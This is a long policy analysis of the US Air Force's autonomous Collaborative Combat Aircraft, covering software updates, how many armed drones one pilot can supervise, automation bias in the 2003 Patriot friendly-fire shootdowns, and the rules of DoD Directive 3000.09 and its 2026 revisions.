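The Air Force wants to change the software often. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* says the design allows "continuous iteration" of autonomy. An officer from the Experimental Operations Unit described mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Shield AI hopes to replace this software overnight, which would mean that slightly different software flies the aircraft each morning.

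Simulation can be fast enough to test for rare mistakes. At the speed of Sun and Tan's simulator, one computer can run 6,240 ten-minute fights in ten hours. Testing for a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 fights takes roughly 30,000 fights, which five computers can run in the same time. This works only if the simulator can produce the mistake. Flight tests are much slower, and so is the human work of finding out why a simulated aircraft did something strange.

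Run-time assurance can save much of this work. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the main software changes. Engineers can load new tactics overnight without changing the altitude floor, the boundaries or the weapon lock. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the software the monitor supervises.

An update that only combines manoeuvres that engineers have already tested is the easiest to check. The program that General Atomics used in the F-35 test works partly this way, turning orders into behaviour within set constraints and "prevalidated control laws", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Changes to target recognition are much riskier. An update that makes the software better at recognising one Chinese fighter could also make it more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for it,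 and an altitude floor or a weapon lock would not reveal the error. The Air Force could allow overnight changes to manoeuvres but require slower tests, with real aircraft and sensors, for anything that affects identification or permission to fire. It has not said whether it will do this.

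## Can one pilot supervise several armed aircraft?

A pilot can probably direct several CCAs at once if the aircraft need only occasional, general orders. Judging whether each may fire takes much more attention, and in a fight a pilot may manage that properly for only one or two. No published test of the CCA gives a firm number for how many one pilot can supervise.

The number of aircraft per pilot matters because the Air Force's promise of human control depends on the pilot's judgement. A pilot who approves each shot without time to check the target does little more than delay it. Kendall imagined up to five uncrewed aircraft per fighter, and Air Force planners later assumed two. In the October flight, the F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A.

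### A formula for the span of control

The span of control is the number of uncrewed aircraft one person can supervise adequately at once. Robotics researchers estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it to measure autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put the robot back on track. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, give the name "fan-out" to the number of robots one person can operate. The usual formula is:

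fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a CCA on patrol can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. The pilot can attend to four others in the meantime, so the fan-out, the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise, is (60 + 15) ÷ 15 = 5. In a fight, each aircraft might work alone for 40 seconds and then need 30 seconds of attention, because the pilot has to examine a target before approving a shot. The fan-out is then (40 + 30) ÷ 30 = 2.3, or two whole aircraft. These times are invented, but they show how much a requirement to approve shots can reduce the fan-out.

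Even this is a ceiling, because the formula assumes that the pilot moves from one aircraft to the next without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an aircraft spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

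They also cite research showing that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. A pilot supervising five aircraft in the patrol example would be busy all the time, with no time left to fly the fighter or watch for enemy missiles. The table shows the effect of each limit separately, using the invented figures.

| Assumption | Patrol: 60 s alone, 15 s of attention | Fight: 40 s alone, 30 s of attention |
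|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 5 | 2.3 |
| Pilot busy at most 70 percent of the time | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Each aircraft waits 15 seconds for attention | 3 | 1.9 |
| Half the pilot's time goes to the fighter | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Switching between aircraft also takes time, because the pilot has to remember what the next one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, so their interaction times include it.

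Averages also understate the workload at the busiest moments. Enemy fighters tend to arrive together, so several CCAs may request permission to fire at once. If five do and each judgement takes 30 seconds, the last aircraft waits two minutes before the pilot looks at its target. A pilot under that pressure would probably still supervise all five aircraft, but spend less time on each check and make worse decisions.

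People can also misjudge how long a robot will cope alone. In tests by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (*Fan-Out Revisited*, 2025), the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots one person could handle. The further a person's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the fewer robots that person could handle.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* provides some evidence to the contrary. It finds that the largest team one operator can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and that the order in which the operator attends to the robots affects how big the team can be. But the simulated robots were surveying an area, where little is lost if a robot has to wait, whereas a CCA that has to wait while an enemy fighter approaches may lose its only chance to shoot.

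### What simulator studies have found

Failing to notice a problem may limit pilots more than running out of time. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. On average, aircraft waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help, but only 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another aircraft. Including the waiting time reduced the estimated number of aircraft one operator could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software that assisted the operator.

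The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, an arrangement known as a human *on* the loop. Even these operators missed things. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, none had operational experience with drones, and none was also flying a fighter.

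A more recent experiment resembled the CCA pilot's job more closely. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 28 people, half of them pilots with military backgrounds, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs. Participants had to destroy enemy air defences and ignore decoys. For each of five contacts, the tablet combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80 percent counted as advice to attack.

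In some missions Scielzo and Lin made the scores wrong. Participants could check them against each CCA's own readings, but they still identified significantly fewer contacts correctly when the advice was bad. They followed bad advice less often, and their average trust was 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in the missions with mostly good advice. But when the quality of the advice changed partway through a mission, their initial trust hardly changed.

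After each decision, the participants also saw a message showing whether they had been right, feedback that a pilot in a war might not get. Without it, they might have taken longer to realise that the scores were wrong.

Scielzo and Lin tried to increase the workload by adding hostile boats that participants had to avoid. Participants who reported a higher workload on a standard NASA questionnaire did worse in only one of the four missions. The researchers suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. Both work for CAE USA, which develops training technology and paid for the experiment, but the result does little to promote the company.

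In one Air Force simulation, experienced fighter pilots watched four CCAs for errors and chose one to strike a ground target, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. An unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce their trust in the others. That is sensible if the fault affects only one aircraft, but if all four run the same software, the others may make the same mistake.

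In a later simulation, seven fighter pilots directed four CCAs while flying their own aircraft. They reported about the same mental workload whether the four were identical or specialised for different tasks. This is mildly encouraging for mixed formations, but it doesn't show how workload grows with the number of aircraft, because every pilot directed four.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) reports a German experiment in which five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to varying numbers of drones, up to seven. The median time to find a named drone on the map was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three and 0.54 with four. Shillig and colleagues think the pilots' awareness declined with more than two drones, but the differences were not statistically significant and the pilots were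 not flying at the time. The experiment is too small to support a limit of two.

Officials' accounts are more confident. Navy F-35 pilots have directed CCAs from touch-screen tablets in a realistic simulator. NextGen Defense describes this as a breakthrough. The simulation shows that pilots can do this, but not how hard they found it or how well they judged their targets.

### Tablets and trust

Fighter pilots already have a heavy workload without a drone to supervise. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* describes a control stick with about sixteen choices for the thumb alone, and a radio carrying calls from every jet in the air. When 34 military aviators flew close formation in an F-18 simulator, they found supervising an uncrewed aircraft significantly harder than using a targeting camera.

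A tablet makes this worse, because the pilot has to look down and use a free hand. General Atomics' vice president for advanced programmes has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear. The company used a tablet in the first F-22 demonstration but replaced it for the second. A better display can shorten each interaction, but it can also make approving a shot so easy that the pilot stops checking.

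Pilots check an autonomous system less the more they trust it, so too much trust lets errors through and too little wastes attention. Scielzo and Lin report that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme estimated trust from how pilots used the AI's controls and where they looked. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, took similar measurements in real flight. Nine pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when the pilots switched the agent off, how often they looked up to check on it, and how hard they were working, but could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about right.

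Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which DARPA partly funded. With the system on, pilots performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. More trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. The pilots also sat inside the one aircraft they had to watch, whereas a CCA pilot would have to watch several from a distance.

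A Navy officer quoted in The War Zone's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* wants pilots to be able to ask an uncrewed aircraft why it did something, as they would ask a human wingman after a flight. This is one officer's opinion, and such explanations would be hard to get from an aircraft that used learned tactics.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. The best-known military examples come from the invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen.

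In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what the Royal Air Force inquiry thought had contributed:

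- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
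- The crew had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes, and the Tornado's equipment for answering the other had a fault that its own crew didn't know about.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Instead, the crew decided to fire, and two friendly airmen died. US Central Command nevertheless found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

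Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any shot. This precaution failed on 2 April. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

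According to Central Command's summary, as described in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, the battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which made the same mistake. In both accounts, a second group of people had a chance to stop the attack but did not.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriots' "largely automatic" way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. The Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With so few real targets, a large share of the alarms can be false even if errors are very rare. The board wanted operators to have more control. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army's own researchers also recommended this, along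 with more expert crews.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned about its automatic mode in 1992. He argues that if the crew is poorly trained, such a system is in effect fully automatic, whatever the official procedure. He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds.

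### How far the comparison holds

A pilot supervising CCAs would face several of the same problems as the Patriot crews. The pilot would often have to judge a distant aircraft by a symbol on a screen, with little time and perhaps a jammed link, and might have to interpret its failure to answer a coded radio query. The pilot's job would be harder in one way, because it includes flying a jet at the same time.

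A CCA pilot would also have some advantages over the Patriot crews. Those crews thought a missile was about to hit them. If a CCA is the only aircraft in danger, the pilot can wait and risk a machine instead of a crew. Fighter pilots also train for years to judge other aircraft, while Hawley says the Army reduced its Patriot operators' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, whereas the Air Force says a human operator will keep the decision to release a CCA's weapons. That general statement leaves open how specific each decision must be. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people treat a confident label than of how often a CCA would attack the wrong aircraft.

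People are not reliable with less automation either. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, local time. All six Americans survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one crewed Kuwaiti F/A-18 was the suspected cause. The useful comparison is between a pilot with good software and a pilot without it, but no public study has made that comparison for the CCA.

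### What could give the pilot more time

Simpler orders are the easiest remedy. If a pilot can choose a rehearsed play in 7.5 seconds instead of 15, the basic fan-out in the patrol example rises from five to nine. But telling an enemy from an airliner still takes just as long. Faster orders improve the decision to fire only if the pilot spends the saved time checking targets, and the Air Force could just as easily use that time to have the pilot supervise more CCAs.

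A second crew member could concentrate on the CCAs while the pilot flies. This would probably improve each decision the most, because someone would have time to examine the evidence and the pilot could still question the conclusion. The F-15E has a second seat, but the F-22 and the F-35 don't. Two people also have the extra work of coordinating, which *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) investigates for remotely piloted aircraft. And if both look at the same wrong label, the second person may only make the first more confident. In 1994, two F-15 pilots both misidentified the same Black Hawks.

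Controllers on the ground or in another aircraft could have more screens, more colleagues and a calmer place to think. Lockheed Martin has tried the airborne version, with a battle manager directing AI pilots, according to Calibre Defence's *Skunk Works shows airborne battle management of AI pilots*. But jamming could cut the controller off just when a CCA needs an answer. Getting approval from a distance can also take too long. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval for a shot at a ballistic missile.

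Approval by category of target would save the most time. The pilot would approve attacks on a type of aircraft in a certain area, and the CCAs would then fire without asking again. One careful decision before the fight could be better than many hurried ones during it, and the approval would still apply if the link were lost. But the pilot would be judging a description instead of a particular aircraft, and could not know what else might fit it. The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was such a category, and the Tornado fitted it. Even if US rules permit this kind of approval, which the next section examines, the human decision would be only as good as the description and the software that applies it.

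## What do US rules require before such an aircraft may fire?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a pilot could approve attacks on a whole category of aircraft. But the pilot could usually do so only with a weapon that senior officials had cleared for such use, because they must approve most weapons that choose their own targets.

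The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It mainly governs which weapons the Air Force may build and field. The law of war also applies, and it binds everyone who uses a weapon. Rules of engagement, the orders for a particular operation, determine when forces may attack, including whether a pilot may shoot at a given jet.

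### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive, classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
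- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its design lets operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. The operator has to keep only the decision about which targets to engage.

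A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a general class of targets or a model of aircraft. A pilot may therefore select four approaching jets as a group and leave the rest of the engagement to a semi-autonomous weapon, but an order to attack every J-20 would not identify a specific target group.

The two definitions can overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend. Read literally, both would cover an aircraft that could choose its own targets but that the Air Force meant to use only against targets chosen by a pilot. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire attack by themselves. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision.

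The directive addresses most of this problem by basing the approval requirement on a weapon's modes of operation. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs senior approval unless another exemption applies, while one with no mode "intended" to be autonomous does not. Whether the CCA needs approval therefore depends on whether the Air Force has given it such a mode, not on whether its software could in principle pick a target. A later update could add an autonomous mode, and under the directive a change that makes an existing weapon autonomous is grounds for a review.

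### The human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does and Pentagon officials have encouraged the belief. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text, which defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved. In June 2026 a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe what the military does in practice.

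Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handled the 2023 revision, described the directive more accurately when he told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. According to Tan, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners may study a bridge for days. But such a loose standard makes it hard to show that a weapon fails to meet it. A commander could argue that choosing the area, the time and the type of target was all the judgement the situation required, even though nobody looked at the target aircraft before the missile was fired.

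### The tests

Testers must try out both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Every such weapon also needs a legal review.

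After initial operational testing, testers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. This would not forbid the overnight updates that Shield AI hopes for, but it would require some testing before each one, though the directive does not specify how much. The directive also treats fast reprogramming as a safety measure, because engineers may need to correct dangerous behaviour quickly.

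No rule sets a maximum error rate. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this doesn't mean eliminating risk by never attacking. That is sensible for a weapons policy, but it leaves officials to decide, usually in private, how many mistakes are acceptable.

### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. The weapon must be approved again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

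At the first stage, they check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and has a credible test plan. At the second, they check that tests have demonstrated the controls and training, and that someone is ready to monitor the weapon in use. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as entering service, so the CCA's flights at Creech and Emerald Flag would not require the second approval.

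Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could cover some kinds of jamming

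The two defensive exemptions apply only when the weapon targets equipment rather than people. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and could matter a lot for the CCA. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. A CCA flying ahead of crewed fighters will often be under threat, and if it shot at a fighter hunting it, the Air Force could plausibly call that defence.

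The directive refers to a separate Pentagon dictionary for the definition of "materiel" and doesn't specify whether the term includes equipment with people inside. Breaking Defense noted that a tank is equipment but usually has a crew, and the same is true of a fighter. A narrow reading would exempt only shots at incoming missiles from senior review, while a broad one would also let a CCA fight crewed jets without it.

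The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers the review and its criteria, but not the general requirements for human judgement and testing. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

### Three ways a CCA might attack

The Air Force has not published the category it assigns to the CCA. The table shows how the directive would apply in three possible cases. The third, a lost link, has two versions.

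| Case | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot picks a target and the aircraft fires | Semi-autonomous | No, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode |
| The pilot authorises attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous, perhaps operator-supervised | Yes, unless a defensive exemption or a waiver applies |
| The link fails and the aircraft attacks a target the pilot had already picked | Semi-autonomous | No, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode |
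| The link fails and the aircraft looks for new targets | Autonomous | Yes, though the defensive exemptions are unclear |

**The pilot picks the target.** This is the easiest case, because the directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to time its own shot. It becomes harder when the target changes. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

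Aircraft scatter much faster. Suppose a pilot selects a flight of four jets, which then split up just as two others cross their path. If the software loses one of the four and picks up the wrong contact, it has in effect selected a new target. The directive doesn't specify how certain a match must be before the software treats a contact as the same aircraft, or set a minimum for what the pilot must know. A pilot who accepts the software's label after one second has still "selected" the target, though with much less judgement than one who checked it.

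**If the pilot authorises attacks on a class of targets**, such as any hostile aircraft in an area, the software would select the individual ones. The weapon would then be autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even if the pilot watches and can call off each attack. That supervision does affect which exemptions are available.

Which category a weapon falls into can depend on what the pilot knows. If a radar aircraft is tracking four enemy jets and the pilot orders an attack on those four, they are a specific target group. They are not a specific target group if the pilot tells the CCA to attack whatever crosses a line and the same four jets turn up. Both orders could lead to the same missile launches, so an outside observer could not tell from the launches which category of weapon had fired.

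The directive allows the Air Force to field an aircraft that can carry out this second kind of order if the weapon passes its tests and gets the required approvals.

**The aircraft loses its link.** The directive does not require continuous communication. A missile that homes in on its target after launch can be semi-autonomous, and by the same logic, so can a CCA that finishes an attack the pilot has already ordered. But if the CCA can no longer complete the attack within the intended time and area, it has to stop or ask an operator, and without a link it can only stop.

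The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. An aircraft designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would still have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need a senior review. Senior officials could, however, approve a design that the 2012 rule prohibited.

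It is also unclear whether a weapon remains "operator-supervised" when its operator can't reach it. The definition concerns the weapon's design, not whether its radio works at that moment. Breaking Defense concluded that a defensive weapon covered by the 2023 exemptions could keep firing after its network failed. This could protect an airbase if an enemy jammed its communications, but it would be hard to call a CCA supervised if it were a hundred miles ahead of a pilot who couldn't reach it.

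### What officials have promised

The Air Force's public promises are stricter than the directive. It has promised that CCAs will not autonomously employ weapons, which would rule out the area order if "autonomously" has its official meaning. Lieutenant Colonel Bartlett's button for designating targets is consistent with the pilot picking each target, but General White's "pilot-defined parameters" could mean either that or the area order.

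In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The same report suggests that military planners expect this to change. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April without announcing it, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

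Doctrine about the future shows that the promise of human control reflects current policy rather than a permanent limit, though such doctrine doesn't itself authorise a CCA to do anything. The Air Force could change its practice within the directive, and the public might not find out.

### Reviews that nobody will discuss

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to say whether any has, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said that the process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system", and gave no reason.

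Breaking Defense noted that the 2019 answer could mean that no weapon had met the conditions for a review, or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the requirement. The later silence could mean that many weapons were approved, that none were, or that there is a policy of never discussing the subject.

There should be a record of how the directive applies to the CCA. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive didn't cover early science and technology work, and Breaking Defense placed the CCA at that stage, but the programme has since moved well beyond it. If the Air Force considers the CCA autonomous and not exempt, senior officials should have approved its development or the Deputy Secretary should have granted a waiver. If the Air Force considers it exempt, the directive calls for officials to document that decision before development and again before the aircraft enters service. The Air Force's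 promises make an exemption more likely, but it has published neither an approval nor an exemption.

Officials may not want to confirm a senior review because doing so would suggest that an aircraft has a mode in which it can choose its own targets, and China could use that information. Special access rules may also limit who can see the file. But the defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the reports are complete, the committees can learn things that the public can't.

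Some outside experts think the 2023 revision made approval easier. It added a flowchart and a working group to advise on which weapons need review. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the old directive hadn't explained how to start the process. Clearer steps are an improvement whether officials approve or reject a weapon. But Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint", and its text supports her.

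### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also required a review every year after that.

The memorandum gives more detail on the revision's purpose than on its wording. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for their use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Having a person watch the system and be able to intervene might satisfy that definition, even if that person does not approve each attack. The memorandum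 does not direct the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relayed a Washington Post report. No release had come to light by early December either, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. It is unknown what the revision changes or will change.

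The department may have missed its deadline, or it may have issued the new text without publishing it, which is possible given that the April targeting doctrine is secret. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the new AI rules may never become public. Under the 2024 defence authorisation act, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should at least learn of any change.

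A week after the President signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that an ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This is a serious concern for the CCA because some of the airfields it would disperse to in a war over Taiwan belong to allies.

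Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, before the deadline.

Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That trust seems reasonable for weapons that fail often, because commanders would have little use for them. It is harder to justify for rare mistakes, because a weapon that attacks the wrong aircraft once in several thousand flights can still be very useful.

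CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised directive should also treat the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons as an autonomous weapon system. Suppose a command network picks an enemy jet, without a person choosing it, and sends its track to a CCA. An official who looked only at the aircraft might conclude that it had merely attacked a target it received, even though software elsewhere had made the selection. The present definition uses the term "weapon system", which could include the network, but officials have to decide where the system ends. The proposal would close that gap and would not necessarily cause delays. CSIS also wants the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner.

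NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. This requirement bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, The Next Web reported. No public information connects Claude to the CCA.

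### What Congress might write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning much of the directive into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, completed on 10 June, would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review process compulsory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer drop those requirements by rewriting its own policy.

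The draft is also more detailed than the directive. It would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give people a way to intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The targeting records would be especially useful for the CCA because, after a mistaken attack, investigators could check whether the pilot had chosen the target aircraft or the software had chosen it from a category.

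The supervision requirement could restrict a CCA that searches for new targets after losing its link, because nobody could then intervene. The extent of the restriction would depend on the final wording. The aircraft might still comply if the law required only a design that allows supervision.

NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would involve in an attack, so the central ambiguity would remain. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, and the Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats. It would ban autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid autonomous attacks with conventional weapons.

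### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for sending the President a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

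It is not entirely clear how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new command requires legislation. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that the President can create one under existing law, and that Congress may need to act only to give it the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants. The memo similarly says that if Congress passes nothing, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has. In early December, support for the command in the defence bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

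The published plans don't place the CCA under the new command or change who may authorise it to fire. Under the 2023 directive, a combatant commander must use a weapon as officials approved it, and can't turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without further approval. The new command might still affect the rules indirectly, because its mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly and its commander would have good reason to press for quick reviews.

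### Who checks the work

The Pentagon is short of people with the time and expertise to apply the directive's safeguards. On 14 October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit office, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the projects in real operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

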